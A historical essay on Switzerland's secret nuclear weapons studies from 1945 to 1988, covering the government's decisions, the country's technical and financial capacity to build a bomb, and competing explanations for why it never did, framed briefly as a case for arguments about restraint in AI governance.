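# Switzerland's abandoned nuclear weapons programme and what it shows about restraint

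## What Switzerland studied and decided, 1945–1988

From 1945 to 1988, Swiss officers, officials and scientists studied, mostly in secret, whether their country should have nuclear weapons and how it might get them. These studies made up Switzerland's nuclear weapons programme, and the country never built a weapon. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, which decides collectively, declared in 1958 that the army ought to have such weapons. It ordered further studies through the 1960s, but in 1969 it signed a treaty committing Switzerland not to acquire nuclear weapons. A military-led committee continued to study the question until 1988.

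Writers on AI governance cite abandoned nuclear programmes like Switzerland's when they argue that states or companies might hold back from advanced AI. How well the Swiss case supports them depends on whether it shows restraint or only non-acquisition. Non-acquisition means that a state does not get nuclear weapons, whatever the reason. Restraint means that the state could have got them and chose not to. Switzerland did not acquire nuclear weapons, but whether it could have built them, and why it did not, are still disputed. Answering either question requires a clear record of what the government had decided at each point.

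Much of that record comes from *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (1996), which Jürg Stüssi-Lauterburg wrote for the Swiss government while working for it as a military historian. For the years up to 1964, he mostly summarised files that researchers could already read in the Federal Archives. For 1965 to 1988, he used internal papers that the Chief of the General Staff had collected on the president's instructions. The English version contains only his introduction and summary, without the year-by-year chronicle, so it is much less detailed on the later period. Readers can check the main dates against Swiss diplomatic documents and the work of historians who have used them.

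### The SKA and its double task

On 15 August 1945, nine days after Hiroshima, Colonel Hans Frick wrote to Karl Kobelt, the federal councillor in charge of the Military Department. According to Mauro Cerutti's *Neutralité et sécurité* (2012), Frick wanted an immediate study of whether Switzerland could use atomic weapons in its own defence. On 5 November, Kobelt called a conference at the Federal Palace in Bern, which founded the Study Commission on Atomic Energy, known by its German initials as the SKA. Paul Scherrer, a physicist at the technical university ETH Zurich, chaired the commission, which included scientists and army representatives. The Federal Council formally appointed the members only on 8 June 1946, a date that Dodis, the online database of Swiss diplomatic documents, confirms. Histories therefore give either year for the SKA's founding.

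The SKA's public purpose was to promote atomic research, but it also had secret instructions, which Kobelt signed on 5 February 1946. These guidelines for the commission's military work, *Richtlinien für die Arbeiten der SKA auf militärischem Gebiet*, dealt mostly with intelligence and protection. Kobelt wanted to know where the world's uranium lay and what foreign plants could produce. He asked how thick the cover over a bunker had to be, how far from an explosion people would die, and whether the SKA could find a way to detect a bomb smuggled in by enemy agents, or to set one off early while an aircraft was still carrying it. The SKA was also to study atomic energy as an aid to weapons, for instance to propel rockets, and to try to use domestic raw materials. Kobelt added that the fate of the country might depend on the work.

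The Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) quotes a blunter line from the same guidelines, an order that the SKA "shall strive to develop a Swiss bomb" or some other atomic means of war. The text on Dodis lacks this sentence and has only the milder passage about rockets and raw materials. The museum's line would make the bomb an official aim from the start. Stüssi-Lauterburg leans towards this stronger reading, writing that Kobelt gave "a rather liberal interpretation" of his classified instructions when he assured parliament in 1946 that the government planned no nuclear armament. Stüssi-Lauterburg thinks an honest statement would have brought irresistible pressure from abroad and ended the plan.

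Whatever Kobelt intended, the SKA had no fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon. It did not even have ordinary uranium, and Swiss officials tried China and South Africa before Belgium sold them ten tons in 1954. Any military progress had to come through civil research, as Paul Chaudet, who took over the Military Department in 1955, told his colleagues in an October 1956 letter that Dodis prints. He wrote that the great powers had built weapons first and turned to civil uses later, but that in Switzerland military use depended closely on civil progress, so the army had every interest in seeing a Swiss atomic industry as soon as possible. Such an industry could give a country what is now called nuclear latency, or latent capability, meaning that it has enough material, plant and expertise to build a weapon but has not built one.

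### The secret commission of 1957

By then the pressure for a weapon was growing. In December 1955 even the finance minister, Hans Streuli, told the government's military delegation that tactical (battlefield) atomic weapons would make the country's defence much stronger. Officers' associations were also asking for them. Anti-communist feeling in Switzerland peaked after Soviet tanks put down the Hungarian uprising in November 1956.

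The "Study Commission for the possible acquisition of own nuclear arms" first met on 29 March 1957. Louis de Montmollin, the Chief of the General Staff, had set it up. He declared its work secret and forbade the members to discuss it with anyone he had not authorised. It had eight members besides Montmollin: four officers, the government's delegate for atomic energy and his deputy, the director of the company Reaktor AG, and Rudolf Bindschedler, the chief lawyer of the Political Department, as the foreign ministry was then called.

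The 1957 commission finished its work in the autumn, and the Military Department passed the report to the Federal Council on 31 May 1958. According to Cerutti, the members considered only the military and political questions, and agreed unanimously that the army needed atomic weapons. They argued that without them Switzerland would be a military vacuum in the middle of Europe, and that an attacker from the east would use everything it had, including atomic weapons, against the weakest point. Nobody examined the science until the MAP report, a secret study of November 1963 on the possibilities of making nuclear weapons in Switzerland.

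Bindschedler wrote the chapter on neutrality. Under its policy of armed neutrality, Switzerland joins no alliance and stays out of other states' wars, but keeps an army to defend its own territory against any attacker. From this he argued that a neutral state had a right to atomic weapons, and even a duty to get them if nothing else could defend its territory effectively. He saw no legal difference between them and other modern arms. He nevertheless spent the next several years restraining the military.

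The army's plans for using the weapons remained vague. Most senior officers thought of them as battlefield weapons. But at a meeting of the national defence commission on 29 November 1957, the air force commander, Etienne Primault, imagined an aircraft that could carry atomic bombs to Moscow. According to the Swiss National Museum, Montmollin said in the same discussion that the army would in some cases have to use nuclear weapons even if this risked considerable harm to Swiss civilians.

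### The declaration of 11 July 1958

The peace movement led the government to go public before it had discussed the commission's report. On 18 May 1958 opponents of the bomb, including well-known Social Democrats, founded the Swiss Movement against Atomic Armament. Five days later, in a briefing that Dodis reproduces, the foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, warned his colleagues that the Federal Council needed a doctrine on tactical atomic weapons or the new movement would put it in a difficult position. In June more than fifty Geneva pastors and professors signed an appeal against Swiss atomic weapons. The radio and the national news agency covered it widely, which infuriated several ministers. On 1 July the Federal Council banned an international anti-nuclear meeting in Basel at which the theologian Karl Barth and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were to appear.

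Cerutti traces the declaration to Markus Feldmann, the minister of justice and police. Feldmann's diary shows that at the Federal Council's session of 27 June he insisted that the government take a position and publish it. He wanted to be able to ask the movement's supporters for a yes or no on national defence. Chaudet was delighted and wrote the draft.

In the version of 11 July, the Federal Council held that the army must have the most effective weapons for preserving Swiss independence and protecting Swiss neutrality, and added, "This includes nuclear weapons." The government then instructed the Military Department to continue its studies on introducing nuclear weapons and to bring back a report and proposals at a suitable time. It did not order any purchase or construction, or set a date.

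Many readers still took the statement for a decision to arm. Christian Bolliger reports this reading within Switzerland in *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (2010), and Ernst Bjeri, in *Suiza y las armas atómicas*, describes foreign commentators who concluded that the small Swiss army meant to put itself on a level with the great powers. On 14 July the Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, told the Swiss ambassador in Moscow that this was the end of Swiss neutrality. West Germany's foreign minister took the Swiss side. On 8 August the Soviet news agency TASS charged that the Swiss government had brought its country into the zone where atomic weapons would be used. The Federal Council replied through the newspapers that it had only laid down a principle, and that although it intended to equip the army with atomic weapons too, it had taken no final decision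 to acquire any. Cerutti thinks the ministers had not noticed how ambiguous their text was, which seems right, given that they were writing in a hurry for a domestic quarrel.

They were even more cautious in what they told other governments in confidence. On 7 October Bindschedler told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would equip its army with nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the three powers that then had them, lost their monopoly. He said the problem did not arise until that happened.

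On 23 December 1958 the Federal Council followed up the July principle with a secret order, which was again an order to investigate. It told the Military Department to study the effects of nuclear weapons and the possibility of buying them abroad or making them at home, and to intensify the search for uranium in Switzerland. Any enquiries abroad had to respect neutrality and be made in close cooperation with the Political Department.

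The condition soon proved useful. France exploded its first bomb on 13 February 1960, and within weeks the new Chief of the General Staff, Jakob Annasohn, persuaded Chaudet to sound out suppliers. Chaudet proposed asking Washington, London and Moscow whether they would sell nuclear weapons on commercial terms, and offering to pay part of the costs of French and Swedish tests and research. Petitpierre replied that the powers would probably refuse and that Switzerland would make itself ridiculous. Worse, he said, the Soviet Union alone might agree, just to embarrass the Swiss. The Federal Council discussed the proposal on 5 April 1960, the date Dodis gives for the minutes, and sided with Petitpierre. From then on, the Military Department needed a new decision by the whole government before making any approach abroad.

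### Two popular votes

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional change by collecting enough signatures, and opponents of the bomb did so twice in 1959. In April, the movement submitted an initiative to ban the manufacture, import, transit, storage and use of nuclear weapons in Switzerland. The Social Democrats, who were split over a ban, submitted their own initiative in July. It would have required a popular vote on any decision to equip the army with nuclear weapons.

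The Federal Council opposed the ban. In a July 1961 report to parliament, it argued that international law, ethics and neutrality did not rule out nuclear weapons, and that such weapons would deter an attacker. But it also said that it had not decided to acquire them and that no decision was imminent. It would leave the question open until Switzerland had a chance to acquire them without compromising its sovereignty or neutrality. In the campaign, supporters of the ban called nuclear defence collective suicide and said that a bomb would make a small country a target. Opponents replied that small, "clean" atomic weapons would soon be possible and that a ban was premature.

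On 1 April 1962 voters rejected the ban by 537,138 to 286,895, on a turnout of 55.6 per cent. The vote split by language. Bolliger reports majorities for the ban in Neuchâtel (70.7 per cent), Vaud (63.7), Geneva (60.5) and Italian-speaking Ticino (52.8), while every German-speaking canton voted against it, some in central Switzerland by more than four to one.

The Federal Council made a different argument against the compulsory referendum in November 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. It said that citizens might vote on nuclear weapons in ignorance if the government kept the details secret. If the government disclosed them, a supplier might refuse delivery or an enemy might learn what the weapons could do. On 26 May 1963 voters rejected this initiative too, by 451,238 to 274,061. The same four cantons accepted it, along with Basel-Stadt.

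These results do not show that voters wanted a bomb. They refused to ban nuclear weapons and refused to reserve the decision for themselves, but they never voted on whether Switzerland should have one. Cerutti argues that two clear defeats for the bomb's opponents encouraged the military and all but obliged the Federal Council to keep the option open. So when the Council in August 1963 joined the treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, over Chaudet's fierce objections, it also announced that Switzerland remained free to decide on its own nuclear armament.

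### From the NPT to the end of the AAA

The government never revoked the declaration of 1958, but it stopped funding the work the declaration implied. Annasohn had asked for 20 million francs over three years. In June 1964, during a scandal over the cost of Mirage fighter aircraft, the government took note of the MAP report and allowed the military a single expert. By 1967 the General Staff's planners wanted a working group that would grow to 52 full-time members, but Nello Celio, Chaudet's successor, let only two or three people work on the subject.

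The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept international inspection of their civil nuclear plants. Willy Spühler, by then foreign minister, proposed on 20 August that Switzerland sign. Soviet troops marched into Czechoslovakia the next day, and the government postponed the decision. It signed on 27 November 1969. Opponents in parliament, above all in the upper chamber, delayed ratification until 9 March 1977, when the Swiss renunciation became binding under international law.

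On 30 April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed the treaty, the Military Department created the Working Committee for Nuclear Issues (AAA). In case the treaty failed, the committee was to give Switzerland the knowledge of a threshold state, one that could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly if it chose to. The planners were worried in particular about a West German bomb. Deliberately keeping the option of a weapon open without deciding to build one is called hedging.

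The AAA was a tiny effort that met 27 times in almost twenty years. From 1970 to 1972 the budget for its tasks totalled 67,949.30 francs, including pay for two physicists who served for part of that time on its scientific advisory council. That is about one three-hundredth of what Annasohn had wanted in 1964 for three years' work. Stüssi-Lauterburg concludes from the rarity of the meetings that the AAA can have done no more than preparatory work, and the small budget supports his conclusion. The Swiss National Museum describes a secret weapons programme that continued until 1988, which is the correct end date but gives a false idea of the programme's scale. However, Cerutti noted in 2012 that some internal papers from after 1969 were still closed to researchers, so the picture of a small and rather idle committee relies heavily on one official historian.

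Switzerland kept its nuclear ambition after the treaty, at least on paper. The AAA's work after 1977 followed a policy document edited by Josef Feldmann, a senior General Staff officer. According to the document, Switzerland had an interest in taking every measure the NPT allowed to secure long-term status as a threshold state. In 1979 the Chief of the General Staff told the AAA to keep a technical study of the subject up to date. But the money went to other work, such as protecting equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and the committee was losing its institutional knowledge. Its members several times discussed how they might buy and store natural uranium as a precaution. None of them mentioned that the state already had five and a half tons in a powder factory at Wimmis, although a Swiss magazine had reported this in 1958. In 1981 the Federal Council put that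 stock under international control. When the German military attaché asked for copies of the AAA's studies in 1985, its technical secretary proposed a swap, apparently forgetting that contacts abroad needed the government's express permission.

On the last day of 1985, the AAA's chairman, Gérard de Loes, asked the military minister to have the Federal Council state officially that Switzerland still wished to be a threshold state. The minister was reserved, and the following year de Loes began to talk about dissolving the committee. In 1987 a member of parliament, Paul Rechsteiner, asked whether the committee still existed and, if so, what its purpose was. The government confirmed that it existed and said it had not decided whether to extend its term beyond 1988. The AAA then voted, with one abstention, to request its own dissolution. Federal Councillor Arnold Koller granted the request on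 1 November 1988, and the committee ceased to exist at the end of the year.

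## Could Switzerland have built a bomb?

The historian Monika Gisler, who published a biography of Paul Scherrer in 2023, thinks that Switzerland never came close to a bomb. In an interview with Joachim Laukenmann (2023), she said that the SKA had orders to examine whether a bomb was feasible, not to build one, and that it gave the question little attention. Its scientists soon saw that the task would overwhelm a small country. After that, she said, mainly soldiers and politicians held on to the idea, and all the work stayed theoretical. Switzerland had no uranium until the mid-1950s, too little knowledge of how to build a weapon, and too few trained people.

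The MAP report, an unsigned 58-page study by a government group dated 15 November 1963, concluded instead that Switzerland could produce a small force of tactical nuclear weapons by itself. This was easier to believe than it would have been in 1946, because Switzerland now owned uranium and ran a research reactor of a kind well suited to making plutonium. Its biggest engineering firms were also developing a power reactor, and the air force had ordered jets that could carry bombs.

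The two views are partly about different periods. Gisler's evidence mostly concerns the SKA, which the government dissolved in 1958, five years before the MAP report. Tobias Wildi reports in *Der Traum vom eigenen Reaktor* (2003) that Scherrer told the commission in March 1946 that a Swiss bomb made from Swiss raw materials was still a long way off. Scherrer was surely right, but his assessment does not show what the country could do with imported uranium seventeen years later. Gisler also suggested that Scherrer would have developed nuclear weapons if he had wanted them, which is hard to reconcile with her view that they were beyond Switzerland's means. The dispute is easier to judge one ingredient at a time.

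### Uranium

Both kinds of fissile material start from natural uranium. A state can enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily. Or it can irradiate the uranium in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and then chemically separate the plutonium from the spent fuel (reprocessing).

The SKA's geologists searched the Alps and found only deposits with less than 100 grams of uranium per tonne of rock. According to Wildi, the SKA also looked for other usable isotopes in Switzerland and tried to get uranium abroad by legal or illegal means. In 1949 Scherrer reported that his group could start building a reactor if someone supplied the uranium and heavy water. Parliament had approved 18 million francs, but by 1958 the SKA had spent only about 10 million, because it could not build a reactor without uranium and the research institutes could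 not use the rest.

The ten tons that Belgium sold in 1954 ended this shortage. The uranium came from Katanga in the Belgian Congo, and a plant in England refined it. Cerutti notes that Britain and the United States approved the sale. About half went to the reactor company at Würenlingen, and the rest stayed at Wimmis. Ten tons was enough for research, but the planners evidently did not think it would supply an arsenal. In April 1964 Annasohn asked for his 20 million francs partly to look for more uranium inside Switzerland.

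### Plutonium and enrichment

The Diorit research reactor at Würenlingen ran from 1960 to 1977. It used heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, to slow down the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Heavy water absorbs very few neutrons, so such a reactor can run on natural uranium. This appealed to Swiss industry, which did not want to depend on the United States for enriched fuel. The design also appealed to soldiers, because its spare neutrons can turn uranium into plutonium suited to weapons. Because the reactor served civil and military purposes equally well, the choice of design is weak evidence of motive.

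In March 1988 a member of parliament named Thür asked the government whether it had meant Diorit to supply a Swiss bomb. His question and the reply are in the record of the Swiss National Council (1988), the lower house. Thür said that more than 90 per cent of Diorit's plutonium was plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon makers want, compared with about 60 per cent of the plutonium from ordinary power reactors. The Federal Council did not dispute his figure for Diorit, but answered that Diorit was a tool for research and for testing materials, that plutonium was a by-product, and that nobody had ever intended to obtain bomb material in this way.

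The answer may be true but incomplete. According to Stüssi-Lauterburg, the original idea was that work on the heavy-water reactor Diorit would train specialists who were particularly suited to weapons technology. The army could have wanted the reactor for this training without planning to use its plutonium.

Switzerland relied on a foreign plant to extract the plutonium from Diorit's fuel. Eurochemic, a company with a plant in Belgium, reprocessed the fuel under a 1968 contract. In 1969 the Swiss institute let Eurochemic keep part of the plutonium, on condition that the company deliver the same amount of fissile plutonium on demand. Canada, where the fuel came from, had to consent. By 1988 some of the plutonium had been returned and the rest was still in Belgium. The contract did not specify the isotopic composition of the plutonium Switzerland would receive, so Thür's 90 per cent may not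 describe what it got. The plutonium also came late, just as the government was preparing to sign the NPT.

The military planners preferred enriched uranium for weapons because they expected it to cost less. But Switzerland had no enrichment plant either. In 1969 the federal finance administration refused to put 1.5 million francs into the next year's budget for developing centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The government had never paid for an industrial plant to produce either material.

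### The accident at Lucens

The reactor at Lucens, in the canton of Vaud, was meant to lead to a Swiss power reactor that industry could sell. In 1960 the Federal Council granted 50 million francs for reactor development, more than it had ever spent on an industrial project, on condition that all the interested firms joined a single national company. In April 1962 the company's president, the former finance minister Hans Streuli, met representatives of a girls' home in Lucens who feared that parents would stop sending their daughters there. He told them that Swiss firms exported turbines and other power-station equipment, and that the economy would suffer if they could not build reactors too. That year he also said that a plant like Lucens could not possibly explode.

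This account comes from a book by Wildi, who deliberately says little about the weapons studies, so it does not rule out a military interest in Lucens. But the industrial motive is enough to explain the project, and it also explains why the project failed. In early 1964 the country's largest electricity company announced that it would build a nuclear power station with an imported American reactor, which threatened the home market for a Swiss one. Sulzer, one of the main engineering firms, left the field in 1967, and the national company then gave up further development. Builders finished Lucens although nobody had a use for it any more.

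On 21 January 1969, operators started the reactor to begin regular service. Water had leaked into the fuel channels and corroded the fuel's magnesium casing, and the debris blocked the flow of cooling gas. One fuel element overheated, melted and caught fire. The tube around it burst, wrecking the reactor and contaminating the underground cavern. Nobody was hurt, but crews took until the end of 1974 to clean up and dismantle the plant.

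There is no good evidence that the Lucens meltdown changed the Swiss government's mind about nuclear weapons, although many popular accounts treat it as the end of the Swiss bomb. Austria's climate ministry, the BMK, writes in *Das Kraftwerk und die Bombe* (2024) that the meltdown put a provisional end to Switzerland's nuclear dreams. The chronology does not support this. Industry had dropped its reactor two years before the accident, and the military planners had based their 1968 plan on enriched uranium, for which they did not need Lucens. The foreign minister had proposed signing the NPT in August 1968. Diorit, the reactor that supplied Switzerland's plutonium, ran for another eight years. The Military Department also set up the AAA three months after the accident, which would be odd if the accident had settled the matter. Switzerland may, however, have lost some engineers with useful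 experience because of Lucens.

### Specialists, aircraft and test sites

Stüssi-Lauterburg believes that no other small state was better prepared scientifically for the nuclear age in 1945, largely because of Scherrer's contacts with the Americans. The SKA's programme produced some 800 books and articles, which Swiss researchers drew on to build Diorit. The government had far less expertise. Its first delegate for atomic energy, Otto Zipfel, was a lawyer who had managed a lorry factory, and his successor was a diplomat. No physicist held the post until 1961. When the General Staff began to plan seriously, it had only a handful of people for the work.

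It is uncertain how much the shortage of staff mattered. The BMK describes a 1960s experiment in which an American government weapons centre asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without access to secret information. They reported in December 1966, and experts judged that their design would work. Switzerland, which had Scherrer's students, could therefore probably have found people to design a bomb. Gisler's point about missing staff is stronger for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which need a much larger and more varied workforce.

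Finding aircraft to carry a bomb was the smallest obstacle. In 1961 the Federal Council asked parliament for 100 French Mirage III S fighters, and the 57 that Switzerland ended up with could still have carried bombs. The planners were less clear about how many bombs they wanted. In 1963, according to The Independent, the army's chief of staff secretly recommended more than 500 warheads of up to 100 kilotons, with an option that included 30 one-megaton bombs for retaliation. On 4 May 1964 the planning section put the initial need at 50 bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons for the Mirage. By 1968 the figure was 400 warheads, some for a guided missile that the army had not yet bought. Such large changes suggest that nobody had worked out what the weapons were for.

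Switzerland, a small and crowded country, also needed somewhere to test. On 8 April 1964 Eugen Studer, the General Staff's head of planning, signed a five-page paper proposing explosions in caverns, in a region where the army could seal off an area two to three kilometres in radius. The test-ban treaty that Switzerland had joined the year before did not forbid underground tests. But five pages are little basis for a test programme, and Annasohn requested 20 million francs that month partly to find out whether tests were possible.

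### The cost on paper

On 28 November 1963, two weeks after the MAP report, Studer's planning office estimated that a programme based on enriched uranium would cost 720 million francs over 35 years, beginning with 20 million for research. It put the cost of a plutonium programme at 2,100 million over 27 years. In 1968 the General Staff's operations section calculated that producing 400 uranium warheads within 15 years would cost 100 to 175 million a year. At that rate, the total over 15 years would have been 1,500 to 2,625 million francs.

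| Plan | Total, million francs | Period | Average per year, million francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium route (1963) | 720 | 35 years | about 21 |
| Plutonium route (1963) | 2,100 | 27 years | about 78 |
| 400 warheads, uranium route (1968) | 1,500–2,625 | 15 years | 100–175 |

For comparison, the first request for 100 Mirages was 871 million francs, or 8.7 million per aircraft. The uranium programme of 1963 would have cost less in total than these jets, which were meant to carry the bombs. On average, it would have cost as much each year as two or three of them. The plutonium programme would have cost as much as about nine jets a year, and the 1968 plan as much as eleven to twenty. Switzerland could have afforded any of these programmes if its leaders had wanted a bomb badly enough.

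There are good reasons to distrust the lower figures, though. Spread evenly over 35 years, 720 million comes to about 21 million a year, but the plant had to be built first, so the early years would have cost much more. The yearly cost in the 1968 plan was five to eight times higher than in the 1963 plan. A larger arsenal may explain some of the increase, but the first estimate still looks very optimistic. The estimates also came from officers who wanted the work to go ahead, and Switzerland had never built an enrichment plant, so they had no Swiss costs to go by.

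Swiss experience with large technical projects was also discouraging. Lucens needed several supplementary credits. In 1964, three years after its first request for money for the Mirages, the government had to ask for another 576 million francs, an increase of two thirds. An overrun of the same proportion would have taken the uranium programme to about 1,200 million francs, and a first enrichment plant would probably have had more problems than a fighter that already existed. The MAP report and these estimates are decent evidence that a bomb was physically and financially within reach, but they don't reliably show what it would have cost or how long it would have taken.

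### How close Switzerland came

The planners' own words are a better guide. The 1968 plan allowed 15 years to build up the arsenal. From 1979 the AAA had to keep up to date a study of how Switzerland could become a threshold state, which implies that it was not yet one. Switzerland could probably have built a bomb in ten or fifteen years of determined and expensive work, provided that its suppliers did not stop it. It could never have built one quickly. In this sense Gisler is right that the country was never very close, but she goes too far if she means that it could not have succeeded. The Federal Council gave up a long and uncertain project, which is a weaker kind of restraint than giving up a weapon within easy reach.

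*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, distinguishes between states that explored, pursued and acquired nuclear weapons, and counts Switzerland only as an explorer. Its signs of pursuit include a cabinet-level decision to seek a weapon and the development of technology with no other use. Switzerland's classification therefore depends on how one reads the declaration of July 1958. Someone who took it as a decision to arm could classify Switzerland as a pursuer, although the order that followed was only for more studies. A dataset that records only whether a state had a "nuclear weapons programme" does not distinguish exploration from pursuit.

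Measures of nuclear latency are based on hardware. *Almost Nuclear* (2015), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, introduced a dataset of plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. By that measure, a reactor, a uranium store and good physicists do not count, nor does sending spent fuel to Belgium.

Better evidence could narrow the dispute. Engineers could check the MAP report's assumptions about enrichment against what centrifuge plants later cost other countries. The General Staff's papers might show whether anyone in Switzerland did practical work on centrifuges or only wrote about them. British, American and Canadian government files could show whether those countries would have cut off uranium and fuel once they suspected a weapon. Scherrer's private opinion is probably lost, because he left instructions for his secretary to destroy his papers on his death in 1969.

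The fissile material has now left the country. In 2014 the Federal Council decided to give up its plutonium store, according to Nuklearforum Schweiz's *Kernpunkte* (2016). The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced on 3 March 2016 that about 20 kilograms had arrived in the United States, leaving Switzerland with no separated plutonium. NNSA's *United States Collaborates with Switzerland to Remove Last Remaining Separated Plutonium* describes it as material for research on new reactor fuel, kept for decades by the Paul Scherrer Institute under international safeguards. According to the Swiss government's press release, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials quotes in *United States brings plutonium from Germany, Switzerland, and Japan* (2016), the plutonium came from Diorit's fuel and had been stored in Switzerland since the 1960s. That date can hardly be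 right for all of it if the stock included the plutonium that was still in Belgium in 1988.

The shipment went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports in *Savannah River Site completes "downblending" of Swiss plutonium* (2026) that the site's operator has finished mixing the Swiss plutonium with a material that makes it harder to separate again.

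## Why Switzerland did not build one

Switzerland could probably have built a bomb eventually, so a lack of means does not fully explain why it never did. Scholars have also suggested that the threat from abroad shrank, that the army lost the money and trust it needed at home, that Swiss ideas about neutrality and defence changed, or that foreign governments made the weapon too risky to pursue. All four explanations have some truth, but they predict different dates for when Switzerland turned away from the bomb, and the actual dates are fairly well known, so they can help to compare the explanations.

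### The threat from abroad

In *Power versus Prudence*, T.V. Paul (2000) argues that states other than the great powers tend to acquire nuclear weapons in regions of high conflict, where they face long-standing rivals, and tend to forgo them where conflict is low or moderate. He argues that the choice also depends on how closely a state's security is tied to that of its allies and adversaries, because acquiring nuclear weapons can alarm its neighbours and make it less safe. Paul groups Switzerland with Sweden. On this view, Swiss interest grew in the dangerous years after 1945 and faded about two decades later, when the danger had receded.

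The early record fits a security explanation. The secret commission of 1957 first met less than five months after Soviet tanks had put down the Hungarian uprising. In October 1958, Rudolf Bindschedler wrote to the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the three nuclear powers lost their monopoly, which also reads like a security rule. Fear of a West German bomb gave the planners a reason to keep studying, but Stüssi-Lauterburg also counts uncertainty over German plans among the things that slowed the Swiss down.

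The government did not follow Bindschedler's rule, however. France broke the monopoly in February 1960, and in April the Federal Council refused even to let the Military Department ask about prices. China's bomb test in October 1964 did not revive the Swiss programme either. Under a new official concept of national defence in June 1966, only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force Switzerland to decide. Five states had them by then, so the government had in effect moved its threshold. The condition probably served mainly to put off the decision without giving up the option.

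It is also doubtful that the threat shrank. Stüssi-Lauterburg cites Jan Šejna, a Czechoslovak general who defected to the West in 1968, as saying that from 1963 the Warsaw Pact's war plan made Switzerland a target for strategic attack as soon as a war broke out. The Swiss did not know this. If they felt safer after 1963, it was because of how they interpreted the thaw between the superpowers, which a theory based on the actual threat does not explain.

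### The Mirage affair

Stüssi-Lauterburg traces the turning point to a scandal over fighter aircraft in the spring of 1964. The Federal Council had requested 871 million francs in April 1961, of which 827.9 million was for 100 French Mirages and the rest for other air force equipment. The government described the Mirage as a finished aircraft that needed only a few small changes.

A parliamentary inquiry later discredited this account in its report, *Bericht der vom Nationalrat und vom Ständerat eingesetzten Kommissionen* (1964), published in the federal gazette, the Bundesblatt. In October 1959 the army's own working group had put the cost at 1,077 million francs. It then lowered the figure, partly by cutting spare parts and partly by moving buildings into other budgets. In January 1961, three months before the government went to parliament, the head of the army's technical division estimated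 the cost at 1,125 million. After parliament agreed, the officers chose American electronics, strengthened the airframe and adapted the jets to Switzerland's underground hangars. By 24 July 1961, the day before the Swiss signed the contracts, officials expected to overspend by 85 million. Paul Chaudet, the minister responsible, had considered talking to the president first, but he ratified the contracts on 28 July without doing so.

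By February 1964 the gap had grown to 576 million francs, of which 356 million was for the aircraft and 220 million for inflation. (The English translation of Stüssi-Lauterburg mistakenly gives 567 million in one place.) Chaudet reported to the Federal Council on 28 February. His colleagues were irritated, according to *Du Mirage au Gripen* (Modoux 2014), and Dodis's summary of the minutes quotes the phrase "peinliche Angelegenheit" (an embarrassing affair). The government asked parliament for the extra money on 24 April. The same day, Annasohn, the Chief of the General Staff, sent Chaudet his request for 20 million francs.

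His request came at a very bad time, because the ministers had just seen how unreliable military estimates could be. On 5 June the Federal Council took note of the MAP report and told two departments to spend about three years preparing the basis for a decision. It allowed the General Staff only one specialist for this work, and it renewed its 1960 rule on contacts abroad. Stüssi-Lauterburg attributes the refusal of the 20 million to the larger programme behind the request, which the planners themselves estimated would cost 720 million.

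When the ministers made this decision, they already knew how angry parliament was. In May the lower house's military committee had proposed blocking half of the extra money, and its counterpart in the upper house had put off deciding. The inquiry cannot have caused the decision, because the lower house did not vote to set it up until 10 June and the upper house until 17 June.

The inquiry was the first of its kind in the modern Swiss state. Its 32 members questioned 51 people and reported on 1 September that the government had misled parliament. They expected 100 jets to cost between 1.5 and 1.7 billion francs, and they were certain that parliament would have refused the purchase in 1961 if it had known the full cost. Because cancelling the whole order would have wasted about 850 million francs, they settled on 57 aircraft: 36 fighters, 18 for reconnaissance, two trainers and one French model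 for tests.

Several of the bomb's advocates lost their posts. According to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Tücken einer Flugzeugbeschaffung*, the government suspended Etienne Primault, the air force commander who had talked of flying atomic bombs to Moscow. Annasohn left soon afterwards, and Chaudet resigned in November 1966 under pressure from his party.

The affair also weakened the military case for a bomb. Swiss officers had argued for years over two ways of fighting. Supporters of mobile defence wanted tanks and aircraft that could counter-attack, beyond the border if necessary, and nuclear weapons suited that plan. Supporters of area defence wanted to hold ground against an invader and had little use for nuclear weapons. Members of the inquiry questioned the mobile doctrine and doubted the value of attacking distant ground targets. The defence concept of 1966 then gave tanks and aircraft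 a smaller role.

Nello Celio, who took over the Military Department in 1967, kept the studies small. The Federal Council had formally approved further work in January 1966, but had put the civilian department for transport and energy in charge of it. The General Staff wanted to use this decision to set up a secret coordination council. Celio delayed the plan and rejected it in May 1968, though the Chief of the General Staff soon got him to reconsider. On 1 July he moved to the Finance Department, which refused the next year to pay for centrifuge development. As military minister, Celio thought it wrong to sign the NPT without getting something in return, and Stüssi-Lauterburg sums up his policy as keeping Switzerland's freedom of action without building a weapon. But by August 1968 Celio hoped Switzerland would accept the treaty.

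The Mirage affair explains very well why the army did not get its money, but it is a less convincing explanation of why Switzerland never built a bomb. In June 1964 Annasohn lost the chance of three years of better-funded study, after which the government would still have had to decide whether to build anything. The government had already shown how reluctant it was to take even a small step in 1960, when the Mirage was still only a proposal.

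### New ideas of neutrality and defence

The political scientist Ursula Jasper thinks Paul's kind of explanation leaves out politics. It uses the same security calculation to explain why Swiss interest began and why it ended, and it treats the threat as an objective fact. In her view, the Swiss had to work out for themselves what endangered them and what neutrality required, and their answers changed over the 1960s. To trace the change, she analysed the government's public statements on the nuclear question from 1958 to 1969 and about sixty articles, pamphlets and reports from groups outside government.

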